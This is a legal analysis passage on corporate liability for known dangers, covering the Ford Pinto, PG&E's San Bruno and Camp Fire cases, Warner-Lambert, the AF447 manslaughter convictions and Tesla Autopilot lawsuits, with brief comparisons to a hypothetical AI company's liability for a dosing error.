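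The California Court of Appeal held that malice includes conscious disregard of the probability of injuring people, so it did not require proof that Ford wanted to hurt its customers. The court found ample evidence of such disregard. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top management knew the tank could rupture at low speeds, knew that fixes were cheap, and went ahead to save money. In April 1971, Harold MacDonald, a vice president, chaired a product review meeting that discussed a report on how much Ford could save by deferring fixes. Under the rule about managing agents, he and another vice president who knew the test results were senior enough for their conduct to count as the company's. Two engineers had told Copp that they knew of the defect but were powerless to change the design. Ford argued that they were too junior to count, and the court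 replied that whoever had decided against a fix must have held managerial authority.

Ford's best objection was that the jury instructions referred to conscious disregard of "possible results". Ford argued that a safer design is almost always possible, so this wording could make nearly any design decision look malicious. The court agreed that the rule should refer to probable injury, but considered the error harmless because the claimants had argued that injury was virtually certain. Ford also cited *Addington v. Texas* to argue for the "clear and convincing" standard of proof, but the court rejected that argument. California has since adopted that standard for punitive damages, so the same evidence would now have to meet a higher standard. An appeal court has to read conflicting evidence in favour of the side that won, so the opinion is not a neutral history.

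Ford complained that the award far exceeded any regulatory fine. Federal law capped penalties for breaking car safety standards at $800,000 for a related series of offences. The court took this as a reason to allow large punitive awards, because fines that small would not deter a mass manufacturer.

### The memo and the fire statistics

The Pinto is famous mainly for a memo in which Ford supposedly decided that paying for burned customers was cheaper than fixing the car. The memo is real, and it compares the cost of an $11 improvement to 12.5 million vehicles, about $137 million, with the benefit of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. With each death valued at $200,000, the benefit came to about $50 million.

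Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the popular story about this memo is mostly wrong. According to a summary of his findings on Overlawyered, a blog about litigation, the memo covered American cars in general, dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, and did not consider lawsuits. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, according to a similar summary in the trade publication WardsAuto. Ford's analysts wrote it in 1973, after the crash that injured Grimshaw, so it cannot explain how Ford designed the car. The finding of malice does not depend on the memo, because the appeal court relied on the crash tests, Copp's testimony and the 1971 report on deferring fixes.

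Schwartz also doubted that the Pinto was an unusually dangerous small car. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on the ethics of the case, repeats his figures. There were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for subcompact and compact cars and 6.8 for all vehicles. But the complaint was about fires after rear-end collisions, and a Ford analysis put the Pinto's death rate from these about a fifth higher than that of other small cars. Schwartz warned against reading much into that comparison because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back, and later Pintos that Ford had already modified.

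These statistics matter because Hand's test weighs the cost of a fix against the harm it would be expected to prevent, so a low price per car does not settle whether the fix was worth making. A 1978 recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles, and fitting them all with the $15.30 package would have cost about $21 million. At the memo's value of $200,000 per life, and ignoring injuries, the package would have had to prevent about 107 deaths to justify its cost. The $2.35 shield would have cost about $3.3 million and needed to prevent only 17. At $2 million per life, those numbers fall to 11 and 2. The case against Ford is therefore strongest for the cheapest precautions. The recall eventually included a plastic shield for the tank.

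### Forty-one days in Indiana

On 10 August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind on a highway near Goshen, Indiana. Judy Ulrich, who was 18, died of her burns, as did her younger sister and their cousin. A grand jury indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide, which carried a maximum fine of $30,000. Indiana defines recklessness as a plain, conscious and unjustifiable disregard of harm that might result, where the disregard involves a substantial departure from acceptable standards of conduct.

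The indictment accused Ford of recklessly designing and building the car. But the judge, Harold Staffeldt, limited the recklessness question to the 41 days before the crash, according to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017). The usual explanation is that the relevant Indiana law was newer than the car, and a state cannot punish conduct that preceded the law against it. Ford had agreed to the recall by the summer of 1978, so the jury had to decide whether it had been reckless in failing to warn owners or offer repairs sooner. Even if Ford had behaved very badly in 1971, it could still have been organising the recall at a reasonable pace in July 1978.

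James Neal, a former Watergate prosecutor, led a defence that reportedly cost Ford more than $1 million. Michael Cosentino, the local prosecutor, had a trial budget of $20,000, according to newspaper reports reprinted in *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025). Cosentino argued that both vehicles were moving and that the van was travelling only about 15 miles per hour faster than the Pinto when it hit. Neal's first witness, a hospital orderly, testified that Ulrich had told him before she died that she had stopped on the road to retrieve her fuel cap. If she had stopped, the collision was much more violent, and a better tank might not have saved anyone. Neal also called a former head of the federal car safety agency, who said the 1973 Pinto was no likelier to catch fire than other subcompacts of that year. These witnesses addressed the design rather than the recall. Neal knew, as *Polishing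 up the Pinto* points out, that jurors might think the car itself was on trial, so he defended the design as well as the recall.

The jury saw much less of Ford's own testing than the California jury had. Staffeldt excluded tests on earlier Pintos because their design differed from the 1973 model's. The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors* reports that partway through the trial he said in open court that he had probably admitted too much evidence, and that he then refused to admit documents Cosentino considered crucial. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that had campaigned against the Pinto, argues that the excluded evidence, the speeding van and the prosecutor's small budget make the verdict a poor guide to future cases.

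The jury first voted eight to four for acquittal and took about 26 hours to reach a unanimous verdict. Some jurors said afterwards that they did not think the Pinto was safe. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* reports that they considered Ford negligent but did not think its decisions met the standard for a homicide conviction.

### Whether weighing costs against lives is reckless

Richard Epstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought the prosecution should never have happened. He argued in *Is Pinto a Criminal?* that negligence law already expects manufacturers to use something like Hand's test, and allows for some deaths in accidents that were not worth preventing. He thought the criminal law should therefore not treat the same calculation as proof of recklessness. He would have convicted Ford only on evidence that its own officials believed the car was unreasonably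 dangerous, not for an honest mistake in the calculation.

Epstein is right that a company does not become reckless merely by putting a value on life, since regulators do it too. That point is in tension with *Grimshaw*, where the appeal court counted Ford's weighing of lives against profits as evidence of callousness. Yet two weeks before that case went to the jury, California's Supreme Court had endorsed a test for defective designs that encourages manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits. A company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to put its analysis in writing.

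But he describes reckless disregard as refusing even to consider a safer design, which would make it very hard to prove. A company could study a $2 fix for a deadly fault, reject it to protect its profit margin, and not count as reckless. The Model Penal Code's test of conscious disregard could cover that company. A written analysis can help either side, because it can show that managers honestly thought a fix was not worth its cost, or that they knew it was and still left it out. The California jury believed roughly the latter about Ford.

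### San Bruno and the duty to look

PG&E's federal convictions in 2016 followed a fatal accident, but none of them was for causing a death. On 9 September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, and killed eight people. KQED (2016) reported that the failed pipe dated from 1956 and had a badly welded joint with a visible crack that PG&E's quality control had missed. If nobody at the company knew about the crack, prosecutors would have struggled to show that PG&E consciously disregarded the danger.

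Federal prosecutors based their case against Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) on pipeline safety regulations, which require a company to keep accurate records, look for threats to its pipelines and investigate the threats it finds. In August 2016 a jury convicted PG&E on five of eleven safety counts. It found that the company had knowingly and willfully broken the regulations between 2007 and 2010, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations*. PG&E knew that its records on larger pipelines were inaccurate or incomplete and did not correct them. It also failed to treat pipelines as high-risk after gas pressure had exceeded the proper limit.

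The jury also convicted PG&E of obstructing the accident investigation. The company had given investigators a policy under which it did not prioritise many of its oldest urban pipelines for proper assessment. It later tried to withdraw the document, calling it an unapproved draft, although it had followed the policy from 2009 until April 2011.

Under rules like these, a company gains less from ignorance, because it can break them without knowing which pipe is about to fail. Prosecutors can use such rules only where a legislature or regulator has already specified what the company must check. Prosecutors in the Pinto case had no comparable rule, since the 1973 model met the federal standards then in force.

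Prosecutors sought a fine of up to $562 million but dropped that request during the jury's deliberations, and the maximum fell to $3 million, or $500,000 a count. In January 2017, the judge imposed the full $3 million, put PG&E on probation for five years under an outside monitor, and ordered 10,000 hours of community service, at least 2,000 of them by senior employees. The company also had to spend up to $3 million on advertisements about its crimes, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*.

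### The Camp Fire

PG&E was still on probation on 8 November 2018, when a worn hook broke on one of its transmission towers in Butte County, California. The hook held up part of the Caribou-Palermo line, which was almost a century old. The high-voltage line came loose in strong wind and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The fire burned more than 150,000 acres and killed 85 people, WNYC's *PG&E Transmission Lines Caused California's Deadliest Wildfire, State Officials Say* reports.

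In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. According to BTW Media, there was one fewer manslaughter count than the official death toll because the counts cover only the deaths that prosecutors attributed directly to the company's criminal negligence. For involuntary manslaughter, California law requires that the defendant created a high risk of death or serious injury that a reasonable person would have recognised, so prosecutors did not need to prove that anyone at PG&E had seen the worn hook.

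The district attorney, Mike Ramsey, published a long report on the investigation when PG&E entered its plea. According to the report, PG&E knew that the line was very old and ran through a canyon with strong winds and a high risk of fire, but it did not know the condition of its equipment. Despite the danger, the company had cut back on inspections and relied largely on ground and air patrols, which were poorly suited to finding wear on a hook high up a tower. Somebody generally had to climb the tower to find that kind of wear.

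Five of the line's towers had collapsed in a storm in December 2012. This was weaker notice than the forty reports of the same dosing error, because a collapsed tower and a worn hook are different failures with different remedies. But it gave PG&E a reason to examine old equipment on that line more closely, and doing so would probably have revealed the worn hook.

Ramsey's report is a prosecutor's account, and no defence lawyer challenged its evidence at trial. The grand jury's records would allow outsiders to check it, but ABC10, a Sacramento television station, reported that a court sealed them in a lawsuit that PG&E funded.

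The judge fined PG&E about $3.5 million, the maximum, or around $41,000 for each of the 85 counts. The company also paid $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation. Prosecutors charged no individuals, so nobody went to prison. Forty years earlier, when a dollar was worth more, Ford had paid about $3.5 million in punitive damages for injuring one boy.

### A known hazard with an unknown trigger

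A conviction is harder to obtain when a company knew of a danger but nobody can explain exactly how the accident began. Warner-Lambert made chewing gum at a factory in Long Island City, New York, using about 500 pounds a day of a powder that stopped the gum sticking to its machines. The powder is normally harmless, but a dense enough cloud of it can explode if ignited. In February 1976 the company's insurer warned that the dust had reached that concentration and recommended an exhaust system and safer electrical equipment.

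Managers made some changes and decided to phase out the powder by modifying the machines. They had modified only one machine by 21 November, when two explosions injured more than 50 workers, six of them fatally. A grand jury indicted the company and four of its managers and staff for reckless manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide.

The New York Court of Appeals threw out the indictment in *People v. Warner-Lambert Co.* (1980). The court accepted that the defendants had known of a broad risk of explosion and was willing to assume the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. But the prosecution could only guess at what had ignited the dust. One theory was a spark from a machine breaking apart, and another was that liquid oxygen had formed on metal cooled by liquid nitrogen and ignited when a moving part struck it. The judges found too little evidence that the defendants foresaw, or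 should have foreseen, the physical cause of the explosion.

The prosecution replied that the trigger was irrelevant, and that the company would have been just as guilty if an intruder had lit a match. The court thought this would make the defendants criminally responsible for any explosion, however it started, until the dust was gone. It drew on an earlier case in which robbers left a drunk man beside a dark highway and a passing driver killed him. The robbers were criminally responsible because that danger was foreseeable, but the court suggested that they would not have been responsible if an aeroplane making an emergency landing had hit him. It also stressed that criminal law requires a more direct link to the death than tort law does, so the ruling would not have prevented a negligence claim on the same facts.

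The comparison with the aeroplane is not very convincing. A warning about explosive dust is a warning that any of several ordinary sparks could ignite it, and sparks are likely in a factory full of moving metal. The court mentions testimony that the machines had overheated before and that metal parts had broken off them. The court might have done better to ask whether the managers' gradual plan was a gross departure from reasonable care, a question it expressly left open.

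New York courts have applied similar reasoning even where the trigger was much clearer. In *People v. Roth*, a later explosion case, a fire investigator was 99.9 percent certain that the victim's high-pressure washer had caused the explosion. The majority still considered the cause speculative and unforeseeable, over a dissent.

### Why the three cases ended differently

It was much easier to predict how the known danger would lead to deaths in the Camp Fire than at the gum factory. Old hooks wear through, a live line falls when its hook breaks, and a falling line can start a fire in dry country. Utilities inspect towers largely to prevent this. PG&E could have argued at trial that nobody knew about this particular hook, but under California's test prosecutors could have answered that a reasonable utility would have checked.

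That answer would not have been enough in Indiana, where prosecutors had to prove conscious disregard. Ford could not argue as easily as Warner-Lambert that the accident was unforeseeable, because its engineers had seen the tank rupture in tests. But most of the damaging decisions came before the 41 days, and Ford benefited when the judge excluded much of the evidence about them.

PG&E also had reasons to plead guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter that had little to do with the strength of the case, which makes the plea a weaker precedent. The company was in bankruptcy and had to finish that process by the end of June 2020 to use a new state fund for future wildfire claims. A long manslaughter trial could have made it miss the deadline, while pleading guilty cost it about $4 million.

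An AI company's criminal liability would similarly depend on how specific its knowledge was. The pharmacy company's forty reports describe one error that could obviously cause a child's overdose, so a prosecutor could easily show that the way the girl was harmed was foreseeable. A developer that knows only that its model sometimes behaves unpredictably is closer to Warner-Lambert. In New York, it might defeat a manslaughter charge because the way the death happened was not foreseeable, but still lose a negligence suit over the same death.

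## Air France and Airbus: manslaughter convictions over known speed-sensor failures

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The accident began when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, a fault that both Air France and Airbus, the aircraft's manufacturer, had seen many times. The hard question for the French courts was whether the deaths were caused by the companies' handling of the earlier incidents or only by the pilots' mistakes. A trial court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter in 2023, but an appeal court convicted them in May 2026.

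### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. It measured its speed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes. The computers received conflicting speeds, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

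The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he mostly kept pulling it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although the original icing fault had lasted about a minute at most.

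The aircraft's design made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed, but the cockpit's warning screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, those readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he apparently responded by pulling up, which stopped the warning.

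### Sixteen incidents and no crash

Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two probes on an A330 or the similar A340. Nine happened in 2008 and three in early 2009. Air France's own pilots reported nine incidents between May 2008 and March 2009, seven with a stall warning. After the crash, the airline searched its flight data and found six more.

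Airbus classified the failure as "major", the second lowest of four levels of severity, so it did not have to notify the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In choosing that level, Airbus assumed that crews were trained in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which tells them what pitch and thrust to set. When the BEA later studied 13 such incidents, it found no sign that any crew had used the procedure. All 13 crews still kept control, and Airbus took outcomes like these as evidence that the classification was right.

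Sixteen incidents without a crash are limited evidence of safety. If each had independently carried a 17 percent chance of a crash, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance that all 16 ended safely. The record could therefore rule out a very high risk, but not a lower one that would still be intolerable in an airliner. An incident in 2003 was a more specific warning. After ice blocked the probes of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled the nose up and set off the stall warning several times before recovering.

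EASA learned of the recent incidents in September 2008 through a letter from Air Caraïbes, a much smaller French airline. After two incidents, Air Caraïbes had decided to fit all its A330s with a newer type of probe. EASA reviewed the problem with Airbus that December and again in March 2009. It kept the classification at "major" and did not require other airlines to change their probes.

Air France asked Airbus about the newer probe in autumn 2008. Airbus replied that it was unlikely to perform better in ice crystals, and that no probe could remove the risk completely. In April 2009, after tests by the manufacturer, Thales, Airbus told the airline that the newer probe seemed significantly better. Within two weeks, Air France decided to fit it to its whole A330 and A340 fleet. The first batch arrived on 26 May, and mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May. The aircraft that crashed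 two days later, on a flight from Rio, still had the old probes.

Air France did less to prepare its pilots. A bulletin in November 2008 described six incidents but did not repeat the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The airline's simulator exercise set the failure shortly after take-off, with no alarms, and pilots said it came as little or no surprise. Neither co-pilot on Flight 447 had practised the procedure at high altitude. By autumn 2008 Air France had concluded that the incidents did not immediately affect safety, but it never fully documented that assessment.

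The BEA found that the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had all focused on the probes and missed how often crews failed to use the procedure. The BEA investigates to improve safety, not to assign blame, but much of the later case against the companies was similar to this finding.

### One set of facts, two verdicts

Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent it to trial two years later. The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. Hepher and Jabkhiro (2023), in *French court clears Air France, Airbus over Rio-Paris plane crash*, report that the judge, Sylvie Daunis, found Airbus negligent in four respects and Air France in one. The Jakarta Post's *French court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2023) reports two failings by the airline. Daunis held that a probable causal link to the crash was not enough for a criminal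 conviction. The prosecution appealed, and the Paris Court of Appeal heard the case again in autumn 2025.

| | Trial court, 17 April 2023 | Court of Appeal, 21 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Airbus careless? | Yes, in four ways | Yes, in four ways |
| Was Air France careless? | Yes, in one or two ways | Yes, in two ways |
| Did the carelessness cause the deaths? | Probably, but not certainly | Yes, indirectly but certainly |
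| Criminal verdict | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Consequence | Liable in civil law | Fine of €225,000 each, plus costs |

The two courts therefore disagreed mainly about causation. Even the first court held both companies responsible in civil law for the same conduct.

### What the appeal court blamed them for

The court published a summary of its findings, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026). It found Airbus at fault for:

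- not adding a cockpit message that would have explained the failure within seconds, once incidents involving all three probes had begun
- not introducing a procedure for recovering from a full stall before the accident, although experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet
- underestimating how serious the failure was, which left EASA without a basis for ordering better training or grounding the aircraft
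- delaying and withholding information that airlines needed to prepare their pilots

Air France's first fault was inadequate training. Its second was making too little use of what its crews reported in 2008 and 2009. The court criticised both how the airline processed those reports and the bulletin it sent to pilots, and said the airline had never set up a working system for learning from experience.

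These six faults do not include the failure to replace the probes sooner. This makes the case easier to prove in one respect, since Airbus could reasonably argue that the newer probes might have frozen too. The court concentrated on precautions that would have helped the crew whichever probes the aircraft had. Several were also quick to take. For example, an airline can rewrite a bulletin in a day but may wait weeks for new parts.

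The finding about EASA is the most open to challenge. By December 2008 Airbus had given the agency a list of 17 cases, and the agency reached the same classification as Airbus. Airbus can argue that EASA knew the facts and was free to disagree. The best answer is that EASA relied heavily on Airbus's own analysis, in which Airbus treated each incident as proof that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed.

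### Whether the pilots broke the chain

The companies blamed the pilots, arguing that the icing was a manageable fault and that a co-pilot's reaction to it was the real cause of the crash. This argument had some force. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings, ignored the procedure and landed safely, whereas the co-pilot on Flight 447 pulled the nose up and kept doing so.

The pilot's reaction was not very unusual. The TAM pilots had also pulled up in 2003, and the BEA found that other crews had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. If a failure predictably confuses pilots, their confusion is part of the danger that the manufacturer and airline have to guard against. The appeal court rejected the argument that only the pilots were to blame, saying the evidence did not support it. In the court's view, each of the six faults had helped create the situation that made the deaths possible.

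The court had less support for calling that contribution certain. Better training would clearly have improved the crew's chances, but nobody can know whether these two men would then have lowered the nose. The court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account, in which the crew's inappropriate control inputs were an essential step.

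Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal and civil cases. Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecution's own submissions at the first trial. Air France also says its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. The Cour de cassation checks whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and does not retry the case. If it finds that the law was misapplied, it can quash the verdict and order a new hearing. The convictions are not final while the appeals are pending.

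### How French law convicts a company

Involuntary manslaughter in France covers deaths caused by clumsiness, inattention, negligence or a breach of a safety duty imposed by law or regulation. Under article 121-3 of the Penal Code, the test is whether the defendant took normal care given its role, powers and means, which is close to the test for ordinary negligence in a civil case. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that anyone at Airbus or Air France consciously ran a risk, which American prosecutors usually must show to prove recklessness.

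The Code makes individuals harder to convict than companies. When a person has contributed to a death only indirectly, prosecutors must prove either a manifestly deliberate breach of a specific safety rule or a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk the person could not have been unaware of. Companies can be convicted without this proof. An engineer who underestimated the icing problem might therefore be innocent even if the same mistake made Airbus guilty.

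Under article 121-2, French law holds a company guilty only if one of its governing bodies or representatives committed the offence on its behalf. The Cour de cassation has overturned convictions where the lower court did not identify which body or representative was responsible. A court therefore cannot convict a company just by adding up what its employees did wrong, but it can convict the company even if the person it identifies is not charged.

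The pharmacy company from the earlier example would face more legal risk in France than in most of the United States. If a child died after nobody with authority had responded to forty reports of the same dosing error, that failure could amount to criminal negligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the causal link between the negligence and the death was certain, which they could do fairly easily if the father had followed the assistant's advice exactly.

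### Gross breaches in Britain and marked departures in Canada

British law requires worse conduct than French law does to convict a company over a death. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls "far below" what one could reasonably expect of the organisation in the circumstances. The way senior managers ran or organised the activity must also be a substantial part of the breach.

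Parliament passed the Act partly because the old law made it very hard to convict large companies. Prosecutors had to find a senior individual who was personally guilty of manslaughter, and a case against the operator of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 and killed 193 people, collapsed because they could not. Jurors can now look at the organisation as a whole. They must consider whether it broke health and safety law, and they may consider whether its attitudes or accepted practices encouraged people to tolerate such failures. A long record of unanswered complaints would be good evidence of this tolerance.

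Airbus would have had a reasonable defence under this test, because it is difficult to say that a manufacturer fell far below the expected standard when the regulator had reviewed the incidents and agreed with its classification. Air France's decision to replace the probes would also have helped the airline, but its weak training would have been harder to explain.

Section 219 of Canada's Criminal Code defines criminal negligence as an act, or a failure to perform a legal duty, that shows "wanton or reckless disregard for the lives or safety of other persons". Courts interpret this as a marked and substantial departure from reasonable care. Section 22.1, which Parliament added after an explosion at the Westray coal mine killed 26 miners in 1992, sets out when an organisation is guilty of an offence of negligence.

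Prosecutors must show that a representative of the organisation, who can be an ordinary employee or contractor, committed the offence. The court can combine the conduct of several representatives if one person doing all of it would have committed the offence. Prosecutors must also show that the senior officer responsible for that part of the business, or the senior officers collectively, departed markedly from the care that could have prevented the offence.

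This rule deals more directly with responsibility spread across several employees than the American cases on collective knowledge do. If one employee of a pharmacy company ignored the complaints and another approved a model that misread decimal points, a Canadian court could consider their conduct together. But a prosecutor would still need evidence against management, such as proof that the head of safety had no system for reviewing complaints.

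### Whether €225,000 deters anyone

Each company was fined €225,000, the maximum under French law, which is five times the €45,000 limit for individuals. That is a little under €1,000 per death for each company. PG&E had paid about $41,000 per count in California. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2026) puts the penalty at a few minutes of the companies' revenue. The fine is too small, compared with the cost of retraining pilots, to persuade a company to pay for the training.

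The cap also takes no account of a company's size. In September 2026 a Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair the same €225,000 over an Air Algérie crash in the Sahel in 2014, allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reports. That sum may hurt a small charter airline, but it is trivial for Airbus. Britain and Canada have no upper limit. Britain's sentencing guideline suggests fines of £3 million to £20 million for companies with a turnover above £50 million. In Canada, after four workers fell to their deaths from a Toronto apartment building in 2009, an appeal court raised Metron Construction's fine from C$200,000 to C$750,000 because the original sum was too low for the offence.

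Dawn also expects the conviction to significantly damage both companies' reputations. The verdict matters to the victims' families too, though not all of them welcomed it. Danièle Lamy, who leads the French families' association, said the courts had finally taken their pain into account, but her counterpart in Brazil was outraged that no executive had been held accountable, according to AeroXplorer's *After 17 years and two trials, a Paris court has finally found*. An executive deciding whether to act on a run of incident reports may fear personal prosecution much more than a fine on the company, but French law makes such a prosecution difficult.

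Delay weakens the deterrent further. The managers who handled the icing reports in 2008 learned only 18 years later that a court considered the company's response criminal. The crash and the investigation, rather than the conviction, prompted Air France and Airbus to change their training and procedures, and they had done so by the time the BEA published its report in 2012.

The ruling may influence other companies more than the two defendants, because it identifies specific precautions. It shows manufacturers that French judges may expect them to study how users react to a recurring fault, as well as repair the part. Companies may respond by collecting fewer reports, but that would be a poor strategy in France, because the appeal court faulted Air France partly for mishandling the reports it received.

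## Tesla Autopilot: what earlier crashes proved

In 2025 two courts in Florida considered whether Tesla deserved punishment for selling cars with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, after drivers had died using it. In February a state appeal court ruled out punitive damages over the death of Jeremy Banner. In August a federal jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages over a crash a few months after his. In both cases, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew from earlier crashes what was wrong with Autopilot.

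### What Autopilot did

On the cars in these cases, Autopilot combined Autosteer, which kept the car centred in its lane, with cruise control that slowed for a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation, which means the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla checked drivers' attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver parked and set off again. Tesla's manual told owners to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere.

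In 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Model S crashed with Autopilot on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, then recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect an inattentive driver. It sent the recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

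The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It also thought the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla began a voluntary recall in December 2023, but still did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, and noted 20 crashes since the recall.

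The recall is weak evidence of knowledge because it came more than four years after both crashes. It could help show that a stronger safeguard was feasible, but Tesla argued that the jury should not hear about it. The case for notice therefore depends mainly on Brown's crash, the NTSB's recommendations and other crashes before spring 2019.

### Banner's case

Banner was driving a Model 3 early in the morning when a truck turned across the highway in front of him, allegedly after running a stop sign. He had set the cruise control to 69 miles per hour, 14 above the limit, and switched on Autosteer about ten seconds before the collision. Neither he nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer and he died instantly.

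His estate sued Tesla for negligence and strict liability. In Florida a claimant needs the judge's permission to seek punitive damages, and the trial judge, Reid Scott, gave it on three grounds:

- Tesla knew of the danger from crossing traffic but did not modify the system or warn of it adequately, and misrepresented the technology in its advertising.
- It let drivers use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic.
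- It monitored drivers through the steering wheel instead of with a camera.

Scott also found evidence that Tesla knew of "a substantially similar accident" and had not tried to correct the product, according to passages of his order that Tesla (2025) quoted in a later motion. *Tesla Autopilot Crash Lawsuit Continues in Death of Jeremy Banner* reports that he also thought some buyers were bound to believe the cars could drive themselves with nobody holding the wheel.

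The appeal court reversed his decision in February 2025. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Kuntz (2025) wrote for a unanimous panel that punitive damages in Florida require negligence as serious as criminal manslaughter. Florida's Supreme Court had applied that standard to carmakers in 1986, when it threw out a $3 million award against Chrysler over a fuel tank that exploded after a rear-end collision, much as in *Grimshaw*. The estate had to show that Tesla knew, or reasonably should have known, that Autopilot was "likely to cause death or great bodily injury".

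The panel found no such evidence. It said Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it. The panel added that Tesla could not be liable for leaving out technology "that it did not advertise and that did not exist".

The word "likely" is difficult to apply to a product that many people use. Almost no car on sale is likely to kill anyone on a single journey, but almost any popular model is likely to kill someone over all the journeys its cars make. The panel did not explain which of these it meant, and relied mostly on industry standards instead.

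Its reasoning is also thin on the earlier crashes. Kuntz mentioned that the estate had identified eight similar incidents, but did not discuss what Tesla should have learned from them. The point about technology that did not exist is a fair answer to the complaint that the car could not detect a crossing truck, but a poor answer to the complaint that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. In the second case, Tesla's cruise control already limited the car to 45 miles per hour off the highway, so the software could evidently tell some kinds of road apart.

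The ruling removed the claim for punitive damages, but not the estate's claim for compensation.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. Autopilot was on, but he had pressed the accelerator to override its 45 mile-per-hour limit and was doing 62. Just over a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

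The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave McGee no warning of them and did not brake.

McGee had 23 strikeouts in the roughly three months he had owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car in park and then driving on with Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. These records are much more specific than general knowledge that some drivers get distracted. There is no sign that any employee had looked at McGee's record, but Tesla could have programmed the car to respond to a pattern like his automatically.

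Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in a Florida state court. Tesla moved the case to federal court, which combined it with a separate suit by Angulo. In June 2025 the judge, Beth Bloom, dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. She allowed two strict liability claims to go to trial, for defective design and failure to warn, so the jury never had to decide whether Tesla was negligent in the ordinary sense. To award punitive damages, however, it needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

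Tesla argued that the *Banner* ruling, issued four months earlier, barred punitive damages. Bloom disagreed, partly because the appeal court had ruled before the evidence was fully developed, when deciding whether the estate could add the claim. She also had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have avoided it, as other manufacturers had. In particular, Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, despite the NTSB's recommendation.

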